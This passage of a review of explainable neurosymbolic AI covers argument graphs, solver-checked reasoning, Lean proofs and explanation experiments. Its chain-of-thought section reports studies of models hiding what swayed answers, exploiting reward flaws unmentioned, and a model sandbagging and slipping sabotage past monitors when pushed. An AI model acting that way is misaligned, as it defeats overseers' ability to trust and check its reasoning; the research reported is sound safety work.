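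- Each unit becomes an argument, and its output is the argument's final strength.
- A positive weight becomes a support and a negative weight an attack.
- The constant that the unit adds to its sum, called the bias, becomes the starting strength. A bias of 0 corresponds to 0.5.

With weights of 1 and −1, the loan example gives a sum of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and a final strength of about 0.55. Potyka checked this way of computing strengths against 14 properties that researchers want from such formulas, such as an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancelling out. The method satisfied all of them, with a small exception for starting strengths of exactly 0 or 1. DF-QuAD did less well, although it was designed for argumentation.

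The graph is perfectly faithful because it is the network described in another way, so it is also just as hard to read. Potyka concedes that such networks remain difficult to understand because they are large and dense. A network with 30 inputs and 20 hidden layers of 100 units becomes a graph with over 2,000 arguments and about 193,000 attacks and supports, which would help an applicant no more than a list of every weight.

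Another obstacle, besides size, is that the arguments in the hidden layers have no content. "Unit 47 attacks unit 112" accurately describes a negative weight, but nobody can say what claim unit 47 represents, so nobody can dispute it or use it as a reason.

A method called SpArX shrinks these graphs by merging units in the same layer that respond similarly to the data. Each merged unit takes the average of its group's incoming weights and the sum of the group's outgoing ones. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, point out that errors accumulate when a program merges all the layers using values from the original network. Their version merges one layer at a time and recalculates the values before merging the next.

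They tested it on 569 breast cancer cases. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 units, the mismatch between the outputs of the original and merged networks fell from 0.0131 to 0.0104. The mismatch between the hidden units and the merged units that replaced them fell only from 0.4342 to 0.4084. These figures are based on squared differences between numerical outputs, so they do not measure how much merging reduced diagnostic accuracy.

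Kim and Lee also measure how hard a graph is to read by multiplying the numbers of merged units in the hidden layers. Even if each of the 20 layers shrank to two units, the product would exceed a million. A shallower network would give a smaller product, but its merged units would still have no names. Like any surrogate, the merged graph may also differ from the network on the case being explained.

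Starting with a small graph may be more promising. *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* (2021) learns graphs directly from data, with the features as inputs, and keeps them sparse so that people can read them. Potyka suggests building a sparse graph of meaningful arguments, translating it into a network, and training the strengths on examples. Towell and Shavlik did much the same with rules in the early 1990s, and their experience suggests a risk that training can change what a named unit stands for.

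### Arguments written by a language model

A language model can write arguments in plain English, which solves the problem of nameless units. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system that uses one to decide whether a claim is true:

1. The language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version, it then does the same for each of these arguments.
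2. In a separate prompt for each argument, the model gives its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the argument is valid and relevant. This becomes the starting strength.
3. DF-QuAD computes the final strength of the claim, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

The claim itself also needs a starting strength. The researchers either fixed it at 0.5 or used the model's confidence in the claim. They tested the system on 500 claims about common misconceptions, 500 that required several steps of reasoning, and 500 from medical exams. Half the claims in each set were true. The table gives the accuracy of two OpenAI models with one argument on each side. "Step by step" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

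| Model and claims | Direct answer | Step by step | Confidence in the claim, no arguments | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

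Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as step-by-step prompting and adds faithful explanations. The last column supports the conclusion about accuracy, but much of that accuracy seems to come from the model's confidence in the claim being judged. Adding arguments to this confidence improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. When the method used only the arguments, its accuracy was 4 to 12 points below that of a direct answer.

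In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that his works were once controversial, has a strength of 0.85, and the opposing argument has a strength of 0.70. The system returns "true" with a final strength of 0.75. If the claim had started at 0.5, these arguments would have raised it only to 0.575, so it must have started at about 0.71. Most of the increase from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore comes from the starting strength, which the system gives no reason for. The explanation is faithful, since DF-QuAD did compute the verdict from these numbers, but a reader who looks only at the two arguments will overestimate their influence.

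The language models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write better arguments.

### What contesting an argument changes

A user who disagrees with an argument can change its strength or add a reply, and DF-QuAD recomputes the verdict. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because of a fallacious opposing argument with a strength of 0.9. When a user lowered the argument's strength to 0.5, the label changed to true.

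The researchers prove that such changes never have the opposite of their intended effect. Strengthening or adding an argument on the claim's side cannot lower the claim's final strength, though it may leave it unchanged. The proof applies equally to bad objections, so a user who wrongly lowered the strength of a sound argument could still move the verdict in the direction they wanted. Contesting a verdict therefore gives people control over it, but makes it more accurate only if they are right.

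In that system, a correction affects only one claim. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system whose corrections carry over to later cases. The paper applies it to treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds one general argument graph for each treatment. Each argument has a condition, such as a limit on the patient's fitness score. For a new patient, the language model only extracts the relevant facts from the case description. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet, and DF-QuAD scores the treatment.

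The tests covered nine treatments for each of 360 invented patients, and an oncologist helped write the rules that determined the correct recommendations. With one language model, plain prompting matched these recommendations 87.8% of the time, while eight versions of ArgEval ranged from 44.3% to 84.9%. With another model, plain prompting reached 86.3% and ArgEval between 62.8% and 88.2%. ArgEval's results probably vary so much because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient.

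The researchers then corrected one version of ArgEval on a single case. It had ranked two unsuitable treatments, a high dose of radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable drug. The two errors had different causes:

- For radiotherapy, the graph included the right objection, that elderly patients usually do better on a lower dose, but the supporting arguments outweighed it. The researchers adjusted the strengths.
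- For surgery, the arguments were sound, but the language model had not recognized that a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, met the conditions for advising against an operation. The researchers clarified two descriptions of the facts it had to extract.

Across all the patients, the match rate rose from 80.1% to 87.8%. This is encouraging because the researchers could use the graph to tell a misjudged weight from a misread fact, which they could not have done from a wrong answer alone. But it is one demonstration by the system's designers, and the scoring was lenient. A score just below 0.5, such as the new one for high-dose radiotherapy, counted as correct both for treatments that doctors should not recommend and for those they might recommend.

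### Where the starting strengths come from

In most of the newer systems, a language model supplies the numbers, whereas MYCIN's came from specialists who could at least say what they meant by them. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compared simply prompting a model for a number with three more elaborate ways of measuring its confidence, across 36 combinations of datasets, models and settings. Dejl and colleagues report that simple prompting worked best. This result does not establish that an argument with a score of 0.8 is twice as good as one with 0.4.

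The scores can also come from training. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) fixed every claim's starting strength at 0.5, so that only the arguments affected the verdict, and allowed any number of arguments on each side. It trained a scoring network to make DF-QuAD's verdicts match the correct labels. A claim counts as false up to a strength of 1/3, true from 2/3 upwards, and uncertain in between. The table gives the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 750 claims split equally between the three labels and on 1,746 real-world claims. The second column averages the accuracy for the three labels, so guessing would score about 33% in both columns.

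| Method | 750 claims | Real-world claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, best trained version for each set | 65.9% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, all with a strength of 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Arguments, strengths from prompting | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, strengths from the trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |

Prompting the language model for each argument's strength was barely better than giving every argument the same strength. The trained scorer did much better and roughly matched direct answers, this time without using the model's own confidence in the claim. Training the language model to write more useful arguments helped only slightly.

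However, the trained strengths may not measure how good the arguments are. The researchers compared each set of strengths with an expected ranking of arguments by quality, where 1 means perfect agreement. The prompted strengths scored 0.88, and those from the trained scorer in the table scored 0.71. Adding training terms, one of which rewarded the right ranking, raised agreement to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on the 750 claims from 67.7% to 58.4%. As with reasoning shortcuts, training on the answers alone rewards any numbers that produce the right verdict, so a weak argument can end up with a high strength and mislead a person who reads that strength as a judgement of the argument.

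The arguments themselves also need checking. Freedman and colleagues note that their system does not tie arguments to retrieved evidence, so an argument may rest on something the language model made up. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models, but this may not help if the models learned from similar text and repeat the same mistake. Under DF-QuAD's pooling formula, three copies of a false argument, each with a strength of 0.6, would have a combined strength of 0.94 unless the system recognized them as the same argument.

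## Language models that call solvers and proof checkers, 2022 to 2026

A language model can give reasons without an argument graph by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The same arithmetic on weights produces both the reasoning and the answer. Nothing forces the answer to depend on the stated reasons, even though the text looks like a step-by-step derivation of the answer.

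### Written reasoning that omits the cause

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples, with the options in the examples reordered so that the right answer was always (A). In another version, they added a remark that the user thought a particular answer was correct. On 13 reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points as the models moved towards the suggested answers. The models wrote plausible arguments for these answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read mentioned the bias.

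Developers have since trained models to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two of these models questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in environments where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most environments its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

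In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both questions and wrote a coherent argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

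These low rates are compatible with the high ones from the hint experiment because the two studies counted different things. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where they knew that something improper had changed the answer, and in those cases the model's written reasoning usually left out the cause. A person with a complaint is most likely to be in the situation Chen and colleagues studied.

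Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, reports that monitorability fell compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or a second program can tell from the chain of thought what a model is doing. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease".

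Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitors, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons unfaithfully on everyday questions. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But the results show that a chain of thought can look harmless when the behaviour isn't, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need other methods besides reading it.

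Looped transformers could make the text a model writes even less informative. They pass their internal values through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen before the model writes anything. Astra uses this design, according to Fortune (2026). Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

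### Handing the derivation to a solver

One remedy is to stop relying on the language model for the derivation. The model translates the question into logic or code, and a solver works out the answer. Take a company policy that employees are entitled to leave after more than 12 months of service, and an employee who has served 14 months. The system could proceed as follows:

1. The language model chooses symbols, such as m for months of service and e for "entitled to leave".
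2. It translates the policy as "e if and only if m > 12".
3. It translates the facts as "m = 14".
4. To test whether she is entitled, a program adds the opposite, "not e", and passes everything to the solver.
5. The solver finds that no values satisfy all the constraints, because 14 is greater than 12, which makes e true. Her entitlement therefore follows from the policy and the facts.

If the constraints are consistent with both e and "not e", neither answer follows, and the program can report that information is missing. Otherwise, the derivation is the justification. It is faithful in the same sense as a derivation in DeepProbLog, but it doesn't explain why the language model translated the text as it did. A planted hint could still influence the translation, but only through a symbol or rule that a reader can compare with the policy.

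Four systems from 2023 established the approach. Pan, Albalak and colleagues, in *Logic-LM*, used different solvers for different kinds of problem and sent error messages back to the language model so that it could repair its translation. The table gives their results with GPT-4, next to GPT-4's accuracy with a chain of thought and no solver:

| Test | Chain of thought | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (chains of simple rules about invented categories) | 98.8% | 83.2% |
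| ProofWriter (longer chains, some with no answer) | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| FOLIO (short texts written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 35.1% | 43.0% |

In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues had a language model translate each problem into formal logic ten times, ran a theorem prover on every version and took the most common answer. With GPT-4, this method beat chain-of-thought prompting by 26 percentage points on ProofWriter but did no better on FOLIO, whose sentences are harder to translate. StarCoder+, a much smaller open model, used with the prover, also beat GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting on ProofWriter.

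*SatLM*, by Xi Ye, Qiaochu Chen and colleagues, has the language model state constraints and leaves the solution to the solver. If the model instead writes a program that computes the answer step by step, it must plan the solution itself. The researchers reported a 23% advantage over this alternative on arithmetic problems that involve systems of equations. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, mixes ordinary-language subquestions with code, which makes the translation easier to follow. The method beat an ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 tests, with relative gains of 21.4% on questions about family relationships and between 3.4% and 6.3% on the other kinds of task.

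These margins can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. GPT-4 already did better without a solver on PrOntoQA, and models have improved greatly since. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) found that a solver helps mainly when a problem leaves little unstated but has many combinations to search, as in a large seating puzzle. GPT-4o did better alone on shallow deductions. Current models can also write and run solver code as part of their reasoning, so comparing a model with and without a solver is less meaningful than it used to be. The stronger argument for a solver today is that someone can check its derivation.

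### An employee with exactly 12 months' service

Suppose the language model translates "after more than 12 months" as "at least 12 months", an easy slip in either English or code. For an employee who has served exactly 12 months, the solver then derives:

1. m = 12 (given).
2. She is entitled to leave if and only if m ≥ 12 (rule).
3. She is entitled to leave (from 1 and 2).

The proof is valid and the fact about her is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because line 2 misstates the company's policy. A proof checker would still accept the proof every time. The system misread a sentence, which affects the derivation in a similar way to the image network's confusion of pedestrians with red lights.

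Ordinary testing could easily miss the mistake. If service ranges from 0 to 60 whole months, the two rules give different results for only one of the 61 values. A tester who tried 20 values at random would miss that value about 72% of the time.

A solver can compare two translations of the same policy and find a case where they disagree. Suppose an engineer has a leave policy translated a second time and gets "m > 12", where m is months of service. The engineer asks the solver for a value of m on which the two versions disagree, and it returns m = 12. A manager can then read the policy and decide, without reading either formula, whether someone with exactly 12 months' service should get leave.

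This comparison would miss other mistakes. The policy grants leave to people with more than 12 months' service but doesn't say outright that nobody else gets it. If the model writes "if m > 12, then e", the solver can't conclude anything about someone with 10 months. If it writes "if and only if", the solver can prove a refusal, but only by relying on words that the model added. An employee with 12 months and ten days has served more than 12 months, but if m counts only completed months, then m = 12 and even a rule that looks correct would deny her leave. Two translations that both count completed months would agree on this wrong answer.

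### How often translations fail

Measured translation error rates vary widely with the kind of text. In an early test, Wu, Jiang and colleagues found that a language model perfectly translated 25.3% of mathematical competition problems into the language of Isabelle, a proof checker (*Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, 2022). Current models do far better, but the early results are still useful because they include separate figures for how often a translation ran and how often it produced the right answer.

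In Logic-LM, 32.6% of GPT-4's first translations of the law school puzzles into logic ran. After the model revised its work using error messages, 39.8% ran, but the share of correct answers among the translations that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. The error messages helped the model write logic that the solver could process, but a translation with "≥" in place of ">" still runs and produces no error message.

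For the remaining 60% of those puzzles, Logic-LM fell back on GPT-4's chain of thought. A fallback is sensible if the only aim is to score well, but these answers came without a derivation, and the 43.0% in the table combines them with the solver's answers. Anyone who claims that such a system justifies its answers should report how often the solver supplied them.

Translations also fail when they omit facts that the text leaves for readers to supply. If a passage places someone in Paris and the question is whether she is in France, the solver cannot answer unless the language model adds that Paris is in France. Olausson and colleagues found such missing background among LINC's main sources of error. The model has to add enough common knowledge to complete the proof without inventing a premise that the text doesn't support.

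Translating the same text several times and comparing the results reduces random mistakes. Suppose a model makes the same error in 10% of its translations, independently each time. With three translations and a majority vote, the result contains the error 2.8% of the time. If the program answers only when all three agree, that falls to 0.1%, but the program gives no answer in 27% of cases. The errors may not be independent, though. If the policy contained the vaguer phrase "after 12 months", the same model might translate it as "at least 12" in all three attempts.

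### Explanations revised by a theorem prover

The solver's feedback can also improve the explanation itself. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) did this in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*. Suppose the premise is that a man is playing a violin outside a station, the claim is that he is making music, and the explanation offered is that a violin is an instrument. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, would treat it roughly as follows:

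1. A language model translates the premise, the explanation and the claim into logic, and drafts an outline of a proof.
2. Isabelle checks the translation. If it contains a syntax error, the language model receives the message and corrects it.
3. Isabelle attempts the proof and gets stuck, because nothing connects playing an instrument with making music.
4. The language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, here by adding that anyone who plays an instrument is making music.
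5. The cycle repeats until the proof succeeds or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

With GPT-4, the share of explanations that Isabelle could verify rose from 36% to 84% for descriptions of everyday scenes, and from 12% to 55% and 2% to 37% on two sets of school science questions. The low starting figures suggest that ordinary explanations leave a lot unstated, though some of the failures came from bad translations of acceptable explanations. In a 2025 successor, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, the same group tried to keep the translation close to the original sentence. They reported further gains in refinement of 29.5% to 51.5%, with fewer rounds of revision.

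Isabelle can detect a gap in an argument, but it cannot check whether the statement that fills the gap is true. For example, the false statement "Anyone who holds an instrument is making music" would complete some proofs. Each additional round of refinement gives the language model another chance to add a premise that completes the proof but may be false, so human reviewers should most carefully check the sentences added during refinement.

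### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, that combines language models with a solver. A company uploads a document such as its leave policy. A language model extracts variables and rules from it, and the company's staff review and test them. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. The solver then checks whether the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it, or is consistent with it but doesn't follow from it. The service can also report that the translations differ too much for it to reach a verdict, or that the statements or rules contradict one another.

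The last result is important because anything follows from a contradiction. If one rule grants leave at exactly 12 months and another refuses it, a solver could "prove" any claim about an employee who has worked for 12 months, even one unrelated to leave. The service has to detect such conflicts before it issues a certificate.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon researchers, describes the measure more precisely as soundness. The system translates each statement several times and checks that the versions are logically equivalent. Its soundness was above 99%, which the researchers explain as a near-zero rate of false positives, meaning that it very seldom certified an invalid statement.

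A company could easily mistake the number for the share of its chatbot's answers that the service will clear. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, half of them correct. If the service certifies 150 correct answers and one wrong one, more than 99% of its certificates are right, and it has wrongly certified only 0.2% of the incorrect answers. But it has failed to confirm 350 of the 500 correct ones. This could be a good tradeoff if unconfirmed answers go to a human adviser, but it would seriously disappoint a company that expected the service to clear 99% of its chatbot's answers.

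Translating the answers repeatedly also cannot fix errors in the policy they are checked against. If a reviewer overlooked "≥" in the leave rule, the service would certify the wrong answer even if every translation of "I have worked here for exactly 12 months" were perfect. The most important human check is therefore the one before deployment, and reviewers should concentrate on boundary cases, such as the one a solver finds by comparing two versions of a rule.

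### NEURON's account of heart failure

Many systems described as neurosymbolic write their explanations without a solver. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe one that predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. It uses symbolic knowledge from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary whose hierarchy places each specific condition under broader categories.

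The system converts each term's position in the hierarchy into a list of numbers and combines the lists for a patient's diagnoses into 32 numbers. It also counts how many diagnoses fall into each broad category. A conventional model receives these values and 18 ordinary measurements, such as age, urine output and blood oxygen. SHAP ranks the factors behind the prediction, and a language model turns the ranking into a short text. The language model also has access to the patient's notes, the relevant SNOMED terms and a table of clinical thresholds.

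Adding the vocabulary improved the predictions modestly. Across four types of model, the AUC rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. XGBoost had the highest AUC, 0.77, but at the threshold the researchers used, it identified only 18% of the patients who died, compared with 20% without the vocabulary.

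To compare the texts with a plain written version of the SHAP values, the researchers had a second language model score both from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | SHAP values as text | NEURON's text |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model's inputs and factors | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Medically plausible | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Useful | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Helps the reader make sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

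Almost all of the improvement is in how the explanation reads. The faithfulness score barely changed, and a language model's rating is weak evidence of faithfulness. No clinicians took part, although the researchers plan a study with them. The 30 test runs reused the same patient data, so they measure how much the text varies between attempts, not how well the system would explain other patients' cases.

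NEURON's symbolic part is hardest to follow at the point where it affects the prediction. A patient's SNOMED terms affect the risk through 32 numbers that have no individual meaning, so NEURON combines the numbers into a single factor before it writes the explanation. The explanation can cite the terms, but a clinician cannot tell from it how they raised or lowered the risk. NEURON also instructs the language model not to mention SHAP or the model's internal mechanics. This makes the text easier to read but makes it harder for the clinician to distinguish facts that influenced the prediction from facts that the language model found in the notes.

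Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the language model still introduced information from outside its sources, despite explicit rules against it. Some texts from a smaller model stated that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the record showed neither. A simple program could catch this error by translating each claim about a drug into a yes-or-no statement and comparing it with the record. The researchers used ordinary code to generate the sections that list factors and measurements, which is safer than asking a language model to copy them. For the part that interprets the case, they had to rely on prompting and a larger model.

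### Auditing a regulated process

Existing laws and process models can sometimes serve as the symbolic part of a system. Drug manufacturers, for example, already follow formal process models when something goes wrong in production, such as a contaminated delivery of raw material. Staff record the incident, classify its severity, look for the cause and propose corrective measures, and the person who investigates is not allowed to approve the measures. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose using language models for these tasks while the process model determines which task comes next.

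In their example, when the process reaches the step of classifying an incident's severity, a program gives the language model the incident report, the relevant procedures and figures on past cases. The program accepts only "minor", "major" or "critical" as an answer. If the answer is "critical", the process requires a report to the regulator. The program returns any answer that breaks a rule to the language model, with a description of the violation. The language model therefore cannot skip an approval or move to a later step early.

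An auditor reviewing the case later would need three explanations. The process model can show why the step took place when it did, and the program's record can show that the answer met the formal constraints. Both are faithful because they come from the components that made those decisions. The third, why the language model considered the contamination minor, rests only on the model's own written account, which may be unfaithful in the ways Turpin and colleagues found. Rombach and colleagues suggest labelling each part of the explanation according to how far the auditor can rely on it.

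That would prevent a common misunderstanding, in which people trust a poor judgement because the record of the process is complete. "Minor" is a permitted answer even if the contamination could kill someone. The researchers concede that a program cannot formally verify the most useful conditions, such as whether a measure addresses the cause of the problem. They also consider translating regulations into executable rules an open problem, particularly where several regulations apply at once. Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, so it does not show how often such a system would make mistakes.

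### Theorems that a program can check

This division of labour works much better in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or language models can write proofs that a small, trusted program checks step by step. If the program accepts a proof, that proof is sufficient reason to believe the theorem, however the model found it and even if its chain of thought described something else entirely. Justifying a loan decision takes more, because the applicant also needs to know what actually decided her case.

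The translation problem is also smaller for mathematical proofs. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also stresses. But nobody has to read the proof to trust it, and the statement and its definitions may fill one page when the proof fills hundreds. Many of the definitions come from a shared library that other mathematicians have used for years. A leave policy has no equivalent library for "month" or "service", and its conclusions also depend on facts about a particular employee.

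The theorem statement does need careful reading. If it begins "let n be a whole number greater than 5 and less than 4", Lean will accept a proof that n has any property, since no such number exists. A language model can also leave in the file an assumption that supplies most of what was to be proved, or change a definition to make the theorem easier. In *Updates*, a blog post on computer-written Lean proofs, gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers against trusting a proof just because the file compiles. The author keeps the theorem statements in a separate directory and uses two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the proofs against them.

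OpenAI has published mathematics both with and without formal proof checking. In August 2026, it released ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized every argument in Lean.

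On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another internal model, covering 372 families of related results. This time, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company warned that some of those without one might contain errors.

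OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, which would have kept the error out of the other two papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the fatal error.

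Only three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn, but that count reflects only the errors people had found by then. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and a record of its failures would help readers decide how much to trust an unchecked proof.

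Checking proofs by hand is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Formalization takes extra computation, but this may be acceptable for important results. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI reported that the argument for its disputed September solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalize and verify.

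Checking a proof in Lean does not make it understandable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October manuscripts as "AI slop", and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. If that paper had a Lean proof, he could be confident that the theorem was true but still understand almost nothing about why it was true.

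## What tests with people and legal duties show, 2018 to 2026

A loan applicant has to act on the reasons she receives, so their effect on her matters. Experiments can measure three separate effects of explanations. The first is understanding, which researchers usually test by asking people to judge new cases after reading an explanation. The second is trust, or how readily people accept a system's advice. The third is the quality of the decisions people make with the system's help, including whether they reject wrong advice. Ye and Johnson's 1995 experiment with auditors measured trust, which can rise while the other two stay the same.

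### Learning from a machine's rules

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a test of understanding for machine learners. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a weak learner only improves its predictions, and a strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner must also teach people its rules, so that those who study them do measurably better than they could by studying the data themselves.

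Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, were the first to show experimentally that a program could meet this standard. Their program, Metagol, uses background knowledge to search for a logic program that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Participants had to learn a relational concept, one that depends on how several things are connected, such as being someone's grandparent. They could not work out the concept from the examples alone, but they applied it correctly to new cases when given Metagol's definition.

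In another experiment, the same researchers studied what makes such rules hard to follow. People's understanding depended on how complex a program was and on whether it contained anonymous symbols, which are conditions the learning program had invented without giving them meaningful names. A short, logically exact rule can therefore still be hard to use if it contains such symbols.

### When an explanation makes people worse

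Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether a machine's rules can also do harm. They define the effect of an explanation as a difference:

effect = average accuracy after learning with the explanation − average accuracy after learning without it

The researchers began with noughts and crosses, but three trials with university students, German schoolchildren and online workers showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which nine territories lie on three islands and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but the resemblance is hard to spot.

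A learning program produced rules for positions that a player could win in one, two or three of their own moves. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

- To win in one move, make the move that wins.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that once your opponent has blocked it you can win in two.

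Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and then answered rotated and flipped versions of the original questions. Everyone learned the correct moves during training, but one group also received explanations in words and pictures that the researchers had adapted from the rules. The main analysis covered 58 of the 90 online workers, 29 in each group, all with first scores close to average.

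The explanations made no difference to scores on positions winnable in one move. On positions winnable in two moves, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028). On those winnable in three, the scores of the group with explanations fell after training (p = 0.005). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. First, a rule must be short enough for people to take in. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimated that the online workers could take in rules of about two clauses and students about four. The three-move strategy has seven clauses when written out in full, and someone who remembers only part of it may play worse than someone who never saw it. Second, applying a rule must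 take less mental work than solving the problem directly. Counting pairs saves a player from thinking through the opponent's replies, but the one-move rule does not reduce the work.

This account fits the results, but the estimate of how much people can take in came from the same experiment it is meant to explain. A second sample was too small to test the account, because its performance analysis compared seven students who had explanations with only two who didn't. People may also be able to take in more outside a game, since a loan applicant can keep the letter and reread it, while the players had to remember the rules.

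Teaching in stages may help with long rules. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that for some pairs of tasks, people understood more when they learned the tasks in one order than in the other. For some pairs, explaining the first task also improved understanding of the second. The paper does not show that such pairs are common.

### Shorter explanations

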